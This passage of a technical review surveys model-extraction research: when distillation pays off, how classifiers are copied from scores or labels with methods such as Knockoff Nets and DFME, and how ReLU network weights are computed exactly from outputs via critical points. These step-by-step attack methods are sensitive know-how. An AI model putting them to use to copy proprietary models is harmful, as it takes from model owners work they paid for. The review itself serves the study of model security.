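Stanton and colleagues ruled out several explanations. The student was large enough, other network designs gave similar results, and extra training pictures helped only a little. They then measured how often a student agreed with a 20-layer teacher of the same design on the pictures the student had trained on. Agreement was 78.95% after 300 passes and 83.3% after 5,000. A perfect solution existed, since the teacher's own weights would have given 100%, but training didn't find it.

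The difficulty is one of optimisation. Training reduces the loss in small steps, and a student that starts far from the teacher's weights can settle at a point where the loss is still too high but no small step lowers it. To test this, the team started students at weighted averages of the teacher's final weights and random ones. When the teacher's share of the average was 25% or less, the trained students disagreed with the teacher substantially. When it was 37.5%, agreement was close to 100%. Starting students from the teacher's own initial random weights made no difference.

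A student needs varied inputs to learn how its teacher behaves in general, but adding more data and more variety makes it harder to match the teacher on all of them. When trained on the most heavily altered pictures, a student agreed with a teacher with the same architecture on only 60% of its training examples.

A copier who sees only the original network's outputs can't start training near its weights, so high fidelity on small networks is weak evidence about large ones. This obstacle is specific to training a copy on outputs and doesn't rule out calculating the weights by other means.

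### A scaling law for language models

Developers of recent language models, including Google's Gemma and Apple's models, have used distillation in pre-training, the main stage of training. Most reported gains, but at least one team found that its students did worse than models trained the ordinary way. In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) trained teachers and students with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens to find out when distillation helps.

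They measured each model by its average loss, −ln p, on the token that actually came next. Their formula for the student's loss Lₛ is

Lₛ = Lₜ + Lₜ^(−c₀) · (1 + (Lₜ/(d₁Lₒ))^(1/f₁))^(−c₁f₁) · (A/N^α + B/D^β)^γ

Here Lₜ is the teacher's loss, N the number of parameters in the student, and D the number of tokens it trains on. Lₒ is the loss the same student would reach by ordinary training on the same amount of text. The other letters are constants that the team fitted to 697 measurements.

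In this formula, the student's loss is the teacher's loss plus a penalty for imperfect imitation. The last factor of the penalty shrinks as the student gets larger or trains on more text. The other two grow as the teacher gets better. Improving the teacher therefore lowers the first term but raises the penalty, and the capacity gap appears beyond the point where the penalty rises faster than the teacher's loss falls. The teacher's size doesn't appear in the formula, so a small teacher with long training and a large one with short training are equivalent if their losses are equal. In a toy problem, Busbridge and colleagues produced a capacity gap by training the teacher on more data without changing its size.

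For a worked case, take a student with 1 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens of text. The team's formula for ordinary training gives

Lₒ = 1.220 + (3355/N^0.408 + 18186/D^0.431)^0.452 = 1.220 + (0.714 + 0.330)^0.452 ≈ 2.24

By the same formula, a teacher with 7.75 billion parameters, trained on 155 billion tokens, has a loss of about 2.00. With the fitted constants, the three factors of the penalty are 0.170, 0.524 and 2.255. Adding their product, 0.20, to the teacher's loss gives the distilled student a loss of about 2.20. Ordinary training would need nearly 190 billion tokens to reach the same loss. A much stronger teacher, with a loss of 1.80, would produce a slightly worse student, at 2.21, although the formula was not fitted on teachers that strong.

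The advantage shrinks as the text grows:

| Tokens | Distilled student | Ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| 100 billion | 2.205 | 2.240 |
| 1 trillion | 2.137 | 2.142 |
| 10 trillion | 2.109 | 2.103 |

The formula's error is up to about 1%, or 0.02, which is more than the differences in the last two rows, so it is too imprecise to show exactly where ordinary training overtakes distillation for this pair. It is better established that ordinary training eventually does overtake distillation, and the crossover comes later for larger students.

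The table also leaves out the computation needed to run the teacher. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, and running a finished model takes two. For 100 billion tokens, training the student needs 6 × 10²⁰ operations and running the teacher needs another 15.5 × 10²⁰. With the same total, ordinary training could cover 358 billion tokens and would reach a loss of about 2.18, which is lower than the distilled student's. Distillation does better if the owner has already stored the teacher's scores or can spread the computation over several students. Busbridge and colleagues found that ordinary training always does at least as well if the owner also has to train the teacher and wants only one student.

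When distillation is not worthwhile, the reason is most often the expense of training the original model, which a copier avoids. But copiers seldom get all the scores. When the team kept only the top 128 of the 32,168 scores for each token, the loss rose by 0.11, three times the benefit of distillation in the worked case. Giving the actual next token 30% of the weight in training brought the loss back to within 0.01 of its value with all the scores, and anyone with ordinary text can do this.

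These results seem to contradict Beyer's, in which a distilled student kept improving long after ordinary training began to overfit. Busbridge and colleagues were unsure why. One difference is that Beyer's student trained on the same pictures thousands of times, while the language models rarely trained on the same text twice. If fresh data is plentiful, a student can learn as much as its size allows from the data alone.

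### The price of a family

*LLM Family Expansion via Distillation and Quantization* (Panferov, Melikidze and colleagues, May 2026) reports what it took to train a family of student models. The teacher was Apertus 8B, an open language model with 8 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens. The team ran it once over 1.7 trillion tokens of high-quality text and stored the top 256 of about 131,000 scores for each token, which took 1.5 petabytes of disk space. They then trained three students on the stored scores, with a 10% weight on the actual next token.

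| Step | Operations | Average score on six tests |
|---|---|---|
| Training the 8-billion teacher | 37 × 10²² | 65.0 |
| Computing the teacher's scores | 1.4 × 10²² | – |
| Training the 4-billion student | 2.0 × 10²² | 61.5 |
| Training the 1.5-billion student | 0.8 × 10²² | 56.7 |
| Training the 0.5-billion student | 0.2 × 10²² | 51.8 |

The last four rows add up to 4.4 × 10²² operations, or 12% of the number used to train the teacher. The paper's text gives the total as 2.4 × 10²², which would be 6.5%. That is probably a misprint, because the same passage puts the share at just under 12%. All the figures are about half of what the usual six operations per parameter per token would give, but this is true for both the teacher and the students, so the percentage doesn't change.

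Guessing would score about 39 on these tests. The largest student kept 87% of the teacher's margin over guessing, the middle one 68% and the smallest 49%. Ordinary models of similar size did about as well but took more computation to train. Qwen3-0.6B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored 52.2 after 6.5 × 10²² operations, more than the whole Apertus family of students used. However, the models learned from different texts, so the comparison can't isolate what the teacher's scores contributed. Sharing those scores mattered because computing them took more operations than training the two smaller students combined.

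Panferov and colleagues shrank the models further by quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer bits. A short round of distillation on about 100 million tokens then recovered most of the lost accuracy, leaving the chat versions at between 90% and 104% of their accuracy before quantisation. Someone who has copied a model can do the same to the finished copy without further access to the original.

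Much larger savings are possible if the student is already pre-trained. Wani, Page and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* that distilling an 8-billion-parameter model from another model's reasoning traces took 2,000 times less computation than ordinary training. That figure excludes the student's own pre-training, which someone else had already done.

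## How well can a classifier be copied from scores, and how much is lost with labels only?

Copies of classifiers for small photographs have come within a few percentage points of the original's accuracy, in some cases using labels alone. How much accuracy is lost without scores depends mainly on the images sent as queries. Labels work about as well as scores when those images resemble the original's training data. With unrelated or synthetic images, copies trained on labels have been 2 to 35 points less accurate than copies trained on scores from the same number of queries. Much of a good copy's accuracy, however, comes from data and pretrained weights the copier already had.

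### The usual procedure

Nearly all of these copies are made by sending inputs to the original and training a network on the inputs paired with its answers. Many copiers then use the half-trained copy to choose the next inputs, and repeat the process until the query budget runs out. The training loss is the cross-entropy used in distillation when the original returns scores, and the ordinary classification loss, with the original's answer in place of the correct one, when it returns only labels.

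Choosing inputs this way is called active learning. Suppose the half-trained copy gives one photograph a score of 0.98 for cat, and another 0.40 for cat, 0.35 for dog and 0.25 for rabbit. The original's answer to the first would probably improve the copy very little, so the copier queries the original on the second. Other methods choose inputs unlike any queried so far, or inputs on which several copies disagree.

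Active learning improves copies in some experiments but not in others. *Army of Thieves* (Jindal, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) compared methods that each used 30,000 label-only queries against a CIFAR-10 classifier. ActiveThief, an active-learning method (Pal and colleagues, 2020), produced copies with 74.2% accuracy, while choosing pictures at random gave 75.6%. In *Attackers Can Do Better* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2025), which used 10,000 computer-generated pictures, active learning raised a copy's accuracy from 73.7% to 78.5%.

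The source of the pictures usually matters more than the rule for choosing among them. In the same paper, the team copied a 34-layer CIFAR-10 classifier from its labels. The original was 93.6% accurate. The copy was an 18-layer network that started from weights trained on ImageNet. The table gives the copy's accuracy when the team chose pictures at random from three sources.

| Source of pictures | 1,000 queries | 10,000 queries | 45,000 queries |
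|---|---|---|---|
| The original's training set | 82.3% | 92.0% | 95.3% |
| Another collection with the same ten classes | 71.3% | 84.8% | 89.4% |
| Pictures from a public image generator | 66.1% | 73.7% | 77.1% |

A thousand pictures from the original classifier's training set were more useful for copying it than 45,000 generated ones. Someone who has neither the training set nor pictures of the right classes must use other inputs.

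### Unrelated pictures and random words

Knockoff Nets, which Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz published in 2019, is still a standard method. The copier doesn't need to know the original's training data, design or even task. They send it ordinary photographs, typically from ImageNet, collect the full scores, and use them to train a network already trained to classify ImageNet. Even if the original recognises only bird species, its scores for a photograph of a bridge carry some information about how it responds to shapes and textures.

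Atli, Szyller and colleagues (2019) tested the method on several classifiers in *Extraction of Complex DNN Models*. With 100,000 queries, their copy of a CIFAR-10 classifier reached 88.2% accuracy, against the original's 94.6%. A copy can be much less accurate when it is made with a narrower range of pictures. In another comparison, where the original was 82.5% accurate, the copy reached 65.7% using only photographs from 40 classes that did not overlap with CIFAR-10's, and 46.6% using only ten such classes.

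A classifier can be partly copied even with pictures unrelated to its task. Zhang and colleagues copied a clothing classifier by sending it handwritten digits, and the copy labelled 66.7% of clothing pictures correctly, compared with 10% for guessing among the ten classes.

The same approach works on text. Krishna, Tomar and Parikh (2019), in *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs*, copied services built on BERT, including one that answers questions about a passage and one that judges whether one sentence follows from another. They queried each service with random sequences of words, arranged by simple rules to suit the task. The queries cost a few hundred dollars, and the copies performed only slightly worse than the originals.

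This depended on both the owner and the copier starting from the public BERT model, which already handled English, so the copy only had to learn the task. He, Lyu and colleagues (2021) also started from public BERT when they copied sentiment and topic classifiers in *Model Extraction and Adversarial Transferability, Your BERT is Vulnerable!*

Random text is also more likely than random pixels to resemble the data the original model was built for. In *Beyond Labeling Oracles*, Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) estimated that a random input falls in the region of real task data about once in ten million tries for a CIFAR-10 classifier, and once in ten thousand for a BERT model that compares sentences. But when the team allowed only as many queries as there were examples in the original's training set, strings of random letters worked much worse than shuffled words or real sentences.

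### Inventing the inputs

A copier with no suitable pictures can train a second network, called a generator, to make them from random numbers. Two such methods appeared within months of each other, MAZE by Kariyappa and colleagues and DFME from *Data-Free Model Extraction* (Truong, Maini and colleagues, 2020). Both train the generator to produce pictures for which the copy and the original give different outputs, because training on those pictures improves the copy most. The copier alternates between training the copy to match the original on these pictures and training the generator to produce new ones on which they differ.

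To improve the generator, the copier has to know how a small change to each pixel would affect the disagreement L. The copy's contribution is easy to calculate because its weights are known. For the original, the copier queries the picture x, then queries it again after a small step ε in a random direction u:

slope along u ≈ (L(x + εu) − L(x)) / ε

A CIFAR-10 picture consists of 3,072 numbers, so the slope in one direction is a poor guide to the best way to change all of them. Testing more directions gives a better estimate but takes more queries. *MEGEX* (2021) counted the queries for two methods, DFME and MAZE. In each round, both make five batches of 256 pictures to train the copy and one to train the generator. DFME tests one extra direction for each picture in the generator's batch and uses 1,792 queries per round, while MAZE tests ten and uses 4,096.

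Such rounds add up to millions of queries. DFME's copy of a CIFAR-10 classifier reached 88.1% accuracy after 20 million queries and 89.9% after 30 million, against the original's 95.5%. MAZE also reached 89.9% with 30 million queries, against an original with 92.3%. However, *Towards Data-Free Model Stealing in a Hard Label Setting* (Sanyal, Addepalli and Babu, 2022) lists MAZE at only 45.6% against the 95.5% original, so its success seems to depend heavily on the original or the settings. The highest figure for a data-free copy in Oliynyk and colleagues' comparison is 94.0%, with 20 million queries.

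These attacks make little economic sense on CIFAR-10. Shafran and her co-authors estimate that having people label all 60,000 of its pictures would cost $2,000 to $2,400. Making 20 million queries would be cheaper only if each cost less than about a hundredth of a cent. At Google's minimum price in 2016, they would have cost $10,000. The calculation would be different for medical scans, which are hard to obtain and need labeling by a specialist.

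### A model trained on a billion photographs

Jagielski and colleagues tried to copy a classifier whose training data outsiders could not obtain. It had 193 million parameters and was trained on 1 billion Instagram photographs. On ImageNet, its top guess was correct 84.2% of the time, and the correct class was among its top five guesses 97.2% of the time. The copier had ImageNet's 1.3 million training photographs but not their labels.

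A 50-layer copy trained on the original's scores reached a top-5 accuracy of 93.00%, compared with 92.45% for the same network trained on ImageNet's own labels. This small gain closed only about an eighth of the gap between the label-trained network and the original. A 200-layer network gained a similar amount, from 93.70% with labels to 94.26% with scores. Using only the top five scores made almost no difference, with results of 93.12% for the 50-layer copy and 94.21% for the 200-layer copy.

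The original's scores helped more when the copier used only a tenth of the photographs, raising top-5 accuracy from 81.86% to 82.71% for the smaller copy and from 83.50% to 84.81% for the larger one. But the best copy made from 130,000 answers had a top-1 accuracy of only 64.5%, almost 20 percentage points below the original's.

The team then reduced the number of queries with semi-supervised learning, which trains on both labelled and unlabelled pictures. They used MixMatch, in which the partly trained copy predicts labels for the unlabelled pictures and then trains on those predictions. It also trains on altered versions of each picture, which should keep the same label. The copier again had the original's training pictures without their labels, and queried the original on only some of them.

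| Queries | CIFAR-10, queried pictures only | CIFAR-10, MixMatch | House numbers, queried pictures only | House numbers, MixMatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 53.35% | 87.98% | 79.25% | 95.82% |
| 1,000 | 73.47% | 90.63% | 89.47% | 96.87% |
| 4,000 | 86.51% | 93.29% | 94.25% | 97.07% |

The originals' accuracies were 95.75% on CIFAR-10 and 97.36% on house numbers. With MixMatch, 250 queries produced a better copy than 4,000 without it, though a person could have labelled 250 pictures in an afternoon. The 250 answers can contain very little of what the original learned from 50,000 labelled pictures, so most of the copy's ability must have come from the unlabelled pictures.

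### Why copies don't repeat mistakes

Fidelity on pictures of clothing reached at most about 93%, even when the copier had the original's exact training set (see the first section). Jagielski and colleagues looked for the cause by fixing the sources of randomness one at a time. When they gave the copy the same starting weights as the original and showed it the examples in the same order, fidelity rose only to 93.7%. The only remaining difference came from the graphics processors, which don't always add numbers in the same order and so round them differently. A tiny difference in one weight changes the next training step, and over thousands of steps it can grow enough to change the label of a borderline picture. Agreement was highest on pictures typical of their class.

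More recent results suggest that how closely a copy can match the original depends on how accurate the original is. Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber measured separately how often their copies repeated an original's correct answers and its mistakes. They used 45,000 of the original's training pictures and gave each copy the original's design.

| Original's accuracy | Correct answers repeated | Mistakes repeated | Fidelity |
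|---|---|---|---|
| 93.6% | 98.4% | 21.1% | 93.5% |
| 97.1% | 98.2% | 51.4% | 96.8% |

A more accurate original is easier to match because it makes fewer mistakes. The original's accuracy isn't a strict limit on fidelity, though the team describes it as a limit. One of their copies agreed with a third original on 91.95% of pictures, although that original was right on only 91.76%. The clothing classifier was about 90% accurate, and its copies agreed with it more than 93% of the time.

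The lack of shared mistakes is probably because a network usually labels almost all of its own training pictures correctly, so a copier who queries it with those pictures receives very few mistakes to learn from. The second original and its copy had more mistakes in common, and the team suspects this is because both started from ImageNet weights.

There is also a theoretical reason to expect low fidelity on deep networks. Jagielski and his co-authors cite a proof by Das and colleagues about statistical-query learners, which are training methods that use only noisy averages over many examples, never the exact answer to a single one. Ordinary gradient descent is one such method, since each step follows the average gradient of a batch. For networks with random weights, the number of examples a statistical-query learner needs grows exponentially with the number of layers. If each layer doubled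 the number, ten extra layers would multiply it by about a thousand.

Trained networks are far from random, and the experiments above show that copies of them can be quite faithful on ordinary pictures. The proof is therefore best read as showing only that no training method of this kind can guarantee high fidelity on every deep network. It doesn't apply to methods that compute weights from precise differences between the network's outputs.

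### Copying from labels alone

The first well-known attack on neural networks from labels was meant to fool the original, so the copy's accuracy was secondary. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, began with a small set of inputs, asked the original to label them, and trained a copy. They then made a new input from each old one:

x′ = x + λ · sign(∂F_c/∂x)

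Here F_c is the copy's output for the label that the original gave to x, and λ is the step size. The derivative measures how each pixel affects that output, and the sign function keeps only the direction of the effect, up or down. The new inputs therefore lie where the copy's output changes quickly, so they help locate the decision boundary.

Each round doubles the set, so 100 starting inputs become 102,400 after ten rounds. A follow-up, *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016), limited this growth by adding a fixed number of new inputs per round after the first few. Three rounds of doubling followed by seven rounds of 400 new inputs would give a total of 3,600.

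*A Review of Adversarial Attacks in Computer Vision* (2023) reports that 96.19% of the misleading inputs designed on a copy of a classifier hosted by Amazon also misled the original. For a classifier hosted by Google, the figure was 88.94%. These rates don't measure how accurate the copies were. On handwritten digits, a later rerun in *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?* (2018) used 64,000 queries and produced a copy with about 96% accuracy.

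Copycat CNN, by Correia-Silva and colleagues in 2018, dropped the starting set of task data and used many public photographs instead. According to figures collected by Oliynyk and colleagues, the original classifier was 95.3% accurate on CIFAR-10. A copy reached 90.0% with 269,000 pictures related to the task, and 94.0% with 3.4 million unrelated ones. Labels for unrelated pictures can evidently produce a copy almost as accurate as the original if there are enough of them.

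Synthetic pictures are harder to use when only labels are available. DFME estimates slopes by changing a picture very slightly, which almost never alters the top class, so the measured slope is nearly always zero. *CaBaGe* (2024), which proposes a successor to DFME, lists the label-only setting among DFME's weaknesses.

Sanyal and colleagues avoided the problem by using the copy's slopes, which they could calculate without queries. They trained the generator to make pictures that resembled an existing collection and that the copy assigned evenly to the ten classes. Requiring this even spread added about 6 points of accuracy, since a class that rarely appears among the answers is hard to learn from labels. With 8 million queries, their copy of a 95.6% accurate CIFAR-10 classifier reached 84.5% accuracy when the collection contained only computer-drawn shapes on plain backgrounds, and 92.1%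 when it contained photographs from 40 unrelated classes.

*Dual Student Networks for Data-Free Model Stealing* (2023) objects that the method isn't truly data-free because the drawn shapes are themselves a dataset. This matters little to someone copying a model, since a short program can draw the shapes. The weaker result with 100 classes matters more in practice. A copy trained on the shapes reached only 43.6% accuracy, against the original's 78.5%, while one trained on real photographs from CIFAR-10 reached 72.8%.

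Jindal and colleagues used only 30,000 queries, all with ImageNet photographs. They trained five pretrained networks of different designs, queried the photographs on which the networks disagreed most, and combined the networks' answers by majority vote. The table shows their best results on four tasks.

| Task | Original's accuracy | Copy's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 92.2% | 83.1% |
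| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 61.4% | 50.1% |
| Everyday objects (256 classes) | 78.4% | 68.2% |
| Bird species (200 classes) | 77.1% | 45.9% |

The bird classifier was much the hardest to copy, probably because telling similar species apart depends on details that few ImageNet photographs contain.

On CIFAR-10, one of the five networks, an EfficientNet, reached 87.6% alone, more than the group did together. But only 54.8% of the misleading inputs created using it also fooled the original, compared with 97.6% for a less accurate member with the same architecture as the original. Jindal and colleagues concluded that the more accurate network had learned the task without learning the original's decision boundary.

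### Scores and labels at the same budget

A fair comparison of scores and labels keeps everything else the same. Sanyal and colleagues' copies reached 91.2% with scores and 84.5% with labels, but the first used 20 million queries and the second 8 million. Oliynyk and colleagues' comparison includes four pairs of CIFAR-10 results in which scores and labels had the same query budget. One pair comes from Atli and colleagues' tests of Knockoff Nets, one from ActiveThief, one from InverseNet, a 2021 method by Gong and colleagues that tries to reconstruct the original's training pictures, and one from a data-free method.

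| Method | Pictures | Queries | With scores | With labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knockoff Nets | Unrelated | 100,000 | 88.2% accuracy | 53.6% accuracy |
| ActiveThief | Unrelated | 10,000 | 77.3% fidelity | 64.2% fidelity |
| InverseNet | Unrelated | 10,000 | 77.8% fidelity | 75.4% fidelity |
| Data-free method | Synthetic | 20 million | 91.3% accuracy | 78.7% accuracy |

Scores produced a better copy than labels in every comparison, but the margin varied widely. The Knockoff Nets result probably overstates the loss, since its label-only figure of 53.6% is far below the 81.6% fidelity that ActiveThief reached with labels and the same number of queries. With labels, ActiveThief needed 30,000 queries to reach 78.4%, slightly more than it reached with scores and 10,000 queries. Withholding the scores therefore roughly tripled the number of queries needed in that case.

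When the copier has real task data, scores have almost no advantage over labels. Shafran and her co-authors gave copiers random parts of the original's training set and trained separate copies on the original's full scores, on its labels, and on the correct labels from the dataset. The three kinds of copy were almost equally accurate on both CIFAR-10 and the sentence-comparison task, and they learned at about the same speed. Scores helped mainly when the copier had little task data and used queries very different from it.

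These findings are consistent if most of the benefit of scores comes from ambiguous inputs. The original classifier usually gives one class a score near 1 for pictures it trained on, so its scores add little to the label. When it has to classify a photograph of a bridge as one of ten animals and vehicles, it may give 0.3 to ship and 0.25 to truck, and the label "ship" leaves out most of that information.

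The result is harder to reconcile with the speech recogniser in the second section, where scores helped a lot even though the student trained on real task data. The recogniser had thousands of classes, many of which sound alike, so there may have been much more ambiguity for the scores to capture. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation directly.

### What the copier already had

If correct labels work as well as the original's answers for training a copy, the original is a substitute for a human labeler. Shafran and colleagues argue that this is true of much published work on extraction. Their copy reached 79.2% accuracy with a tenth of CIFAR-10's training pictures and 92.1% with half, compared with the original's 95.5%. On the sentence task, the corresponding figures were 77.9% and 81.9%, compared with 83.6%.

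Adding unrelated queries improved a CIFAR-10 copy by up to 50% when the copier had 1% of the training data, but by no more than 1.4% when the copier had half of it. The team also altered the original model to give plausible but false answers to unfamiliar inputs, which removed most of the benefit of unrelated pictures. It removed less of the benefit for text, where the unrelated sentences were closer to the real task.

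By their estimate, a copier who needs only 3,000 answers would save money compared with labelling the whole dataset if each answer costs less than 80 cents. However, the copier must already have 3,000 pictures of the right kind.

Pretrained weights can matter even more than data. Zhang and colleagues repeated the Knockoff Nets procedure on a classifier of everyday objects that was 78.4% accurate. They used 10,000 queries, full scores and pictures from the same collection as the original's. A copy that started from ImageNet weights reached 78.1% accuracy, while one with the same design that started from random weights reached 20.1%.

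Oliynyk and colleagues point out that the pretraining pictures overlapped with the original's training data, which made the first copier's task unusually easy. Still, more queries only partly made up for the lack of pretrained weights. In another of Zhang's tests, the original was an ImageNet classifier with 84.5% accuracy. A copy that started from random weights reached 18.1% with 100,000 queries and 77.8% with a million.

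Pretraining also explains why some copies are more accurate than their originals. In the 2025 experiments, the original that reached 93.6% accuracy had started from random weights. Its 34-layer copy had started from ImageNet weights and reached 96.7%, a gain that can't have come from the original's answers.

The generated pictures in those experiments also depended on outside knowledge. The team's copies reached 78.5% with 10,000 such pictures and active learning, while earlier data-free attacks from labels used millions of queries to reach between 30% and 88%. But the earlier methods mostly trained a generator from very little, while this one used Stable Diffusion, which had already learned what cats and trucks look like from a huge collection of pictures. The copier also had to know the ten classes in order to request pictures of them. The review by Oliynyk and colleagues recommends that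 researchers report such help as part of what the copier knows, but few have done so. Of the 47 papers it covers, 29 don't report the copy's starting weights.

### Larger models

Very little of this work has been repeated on large models. None of the 47 papers in the review attacked a vision transformer, the design used in many of the best image classifiers. The Instagram model, from 2019, is still the main test of copying a model trained on far more data than the copier had. Even the larger version of BERT has only about 340 million parameters, which is tiny by 2026 standards.

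Researchers still use these methods. *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026) uses Knockoff Nets and ordinary training on scores as its two standard attacks. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey, describes data-free copying of recommendation systems and newer generators based on diffusion models. Researchers have thus applied the approach more widely, but these papers provide little evidence about how copying changes with the size of the original model.

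Query limits could rule out many of these attacks in practice. In a survey cited by the review, most people who work with deployed AI systems said that outsiders couldn't query their models at all. Some allowed fewer than 100 or 1,000 queries, although unlimited access was the second most common answer. With 250 queries, a copier would need a lot of unlabelled task data, as in the MixMatch experiment.

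Data-free copying looks especially hard to scale up. DFME used 20 million queries, or 400 for each of the 50,000 pictures in the original's training set. At that ratio, copying a model trained on a billion photographs would take 400 billion queries, which would cost $200 million at Google's 2016 price. But there is no evidence that the ratio stays constant. Larger pictures and more classes could raise it, while a good pretrained generator could lower it greatly. With such a generator, the 2025 copies on CIFAR-10 used less than one query per training picture.

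## Can a network's weights be computed exactly from its numerical outputs?

This is possible for small ReLU networks. A copier who can send any input and see the outputs to many digits can calculate weights that reproduce those outputs very closely. This method needs no training data and avoids the limits on fidelity that affect copies made by training. By 2026, researchers had done this for networks with eight hidden layers, though each layer had only eight units and they didn't recover all the weights. Commercial language models don't meet the conditions these attacks require.

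### Critical points

A ReLU unit outputs either zero or its own input. As long as no unit switches between the two, the network only multiplies by constants and adds, so its output is a linear function of its input. When a unit switches, that function changes, so the units divide the input space into regions, each with its own linear function. Such a network is called piecewise linear. A critical point is an input at which the sum entering one unit is exactly zero, so that the unit is about to switch on or off.

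The network f(x) = 3·ReLU(2x − 1) has one input and one hidden unit. Below x = 0.5 the unit is off and the output is 0. Above 0.5 the output is 6x − 3, so the slope jumps from 0 to 6. From this jump, a copier can work out where the unit switches on and that its two weights multiply to 6. The copier can't work out the individual weights but doesn't need them, because any two positive weights with that product give the same outputs if the unit still switches on at 0.5.

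The jump also doesn't show which side the unit is active on. The function 3·ReLU(1 − 2x) has a slope of −6 below 0.5 and 0 above it, so its slope also jumps by 6. It differs from the original by 6x − 3, a straight line that other units in a larger network could supply. Choosing the wrong side would ruin the copy, so the copier has to determine the active side separately.

*Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov, 2020) compares computing a network's weights from its outputs to breaking a cipher. Like neural networks, many ciphers alternate secret linear steps with publicly known non-linear ones. Cryptographers design ciphers so that an attacker who chooses the inputs still can't work out the key, but neural networks aren't designed to resist this kind of attack.

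### Recovering one layer

The copier first picks a random line through the input space and looks for critical points, where the output's slope changes. Jagielski and colleagues found a way to locate one with only a few queries. In the example, the output at x = 0 is 0 with a slope of 0, and the output at x = 2 is 9 with a slope of 6. Straight lines drawn through these two points with those slopes meet at x = 0.5, at a height of 0. The copier then queries x = 0.5. If the output is 0, the interval almost certainly contains just one critical point, at x = 0.5. Otherwise it contains several, and the copier splits the interval and repeats the test. In a network with one hidden layer, almost any line that is long enough crosses each unit's switching point exactly once.

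At a critical point x, the copier takes a small step ε in both directions along some direction d and calculates

D(d) = f(x + εd) + f(x − εd) − 2f(x)

The units that don't switch contribute a linear function, which cancels out and leaves ε · c · |w·d|, where w is the switching unit's list of weights and c is the effect of its output on the network's output. Suppose the unit has two inputs with weights 2 and −4, and c is 3. A step along the first input gives 6ε and a step along the second gives 12ε, so the second weight is twice as large in absolute value. A step along both at once gives 6ε, whereas weights with the same sign would give 18ε, so the signs differ and the weights are in the ratio 1 to −2. The bias can then be found because w·x plus the bias is zero at the critical point.

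The copier still can't tell whether the weights are (1, −2) or (−1, 2), because it doesn't know on which side of the boundary the unit is active. If the layer has fewer units than the network has inputs, the copier can usually find a direction that changes the sum going into this unit alone. Moving along that direction changes the output only on the side where the unit is active. For wider layers, Carlini and his co-authors had to try every combination of signs. Each extra unit doubles the number of combinations, so a layer of 256 units has about 10⁷⁷ of them.

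Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues (2023), in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, removed this obstacle with the neuron wiggle. The copier chooses a small step that changes the target unit's input much more than any other unit's. On the active side the change reaches the output, while on the other side the ReLU blocks it. Other units interfere, so the team repeated the test at 200 critical points for each unit and took the majority result.

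Once the copier knows a whole layer, they can calculate its output for any input and treat the remaining layers as a smaller network. They repeat the procedure until only the output layer is left. That layer has no ReLU, so they can find its weights by solving linear equations built from the answers to earlier queries.

### Why deeper layers are harder

The copier can choose the first layer's inputs freely but can influence later layers' inputs only indirectly. On average, about half the units in the previous layer are off at any given point, and the weights on their outputs have no effect. Each critical point therefore gives only some of a unit's weights. For example, one point might give (2, −4, ?, 6) and another (1, −2, 5, ?). Doubling the second list makes its first two entries match those of the first, so both points probably belong to the same unit, whose weights would then be in the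 proportions (2, −4, 10, 6).

The copier also has to work out which layer each critical point belongs to. With two inputs, the critical points of a first-layer unit form a straight line. The critical points of a deeper unit form a line that bends wherever it crosses the line of an earlier unit. If a line bends where no known unit switches, it must belong to a layer deeper than the one the copier is working on.

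Rounding errors grow from layer to layer. Carlini and his co-authors found that an error of about one in a million in the first layer grew to one in ten thousand in the second, which could make the third impossible to recover. They found more critical points for each unit and solved for its weights again, which reduced the relative error from about 3 × 10⁻⁵ to 3 × 10⁻¹¹ or better.

### From one hidden layer to eight

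Jagielski and colleagues began with digit classifiers that had one hidden layer. Their copies agreed with the originals on all 10,000 test digits for networks of up to 50,000 parameters, and on all but two for networks of 100,000. The errors arose because about one slope estimate in 10,000 was wrong. A single wrong weight also produces a wrong bias, which affects the unit's output on every input. The team could correct much of this by keeping the calculated first-layer weights and training the rest, which raised one poor copy's fidelity from 80% to 99.75%.

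Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov made the copies far more precise. On a network with 128 hidden units, their attack cut the largest error in any weight from the earlier attack's 0.3 or so to about one billionth, but used two and a half times as many queries. They also copied networks with two and three hidden layers.

Canales-Martínez and colleagues tested their method on a much larger network, with eight hidden layers of 256 units and 1.25 million parameters. They estimated that finding all the signs would take about 30 minutes on a computer with 256 cores. But the experiment started from the correct weights and recovered only the signs. The network also classified only 52% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, because plain fully connected networks do badly on photographs.

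Foerster, Mullins and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction*, ran all the steps together and found that recovering the weights, not the signs, was now the bottleneck. Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues (2024) report in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* that these complete extractions covered at most 100 units in two hidden layers. On a network with eight hidden layers of 16 units each, Foerster's team recovered three layers, but after 36 hours they had only six of the 16 units in the fourth.

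Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Deep*, traced the failure to two causes. First, a critical point may give too few equations to determine a unit's weights. For example, if three units are active in the second layer but only two in the first, the copier gets two independent equations for three unknown weights. In one network, only about 6% of the critical points in the fourth layer gave a unique answer. The team made at least 90% of these critical points usable by combining the possible answers from pairs of them. Second, critical points from deeper layers sometimes matched each other and looked like a unit in the layer being copied, so the team developed tests to filter them out.

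The table lists complete extractions in which no part of the answer was given in advance. The last column is the number of queries divided by the number of parameters.

| Attack | Units in each hidden layer | Parameters | Queries | Time | Queries per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jagielski | 128 | 100,000 | 1.2 million | – | 12 |
| Carlini | 128 | 100,000 | 3.0 million | under 1 hour | 30 |
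| Carlini | 40, 20 | 4,000 | 370,000 | – | 92 |
| Carlini | 20, 10, 10 | 1,100 | 230,000 | – | 206 |
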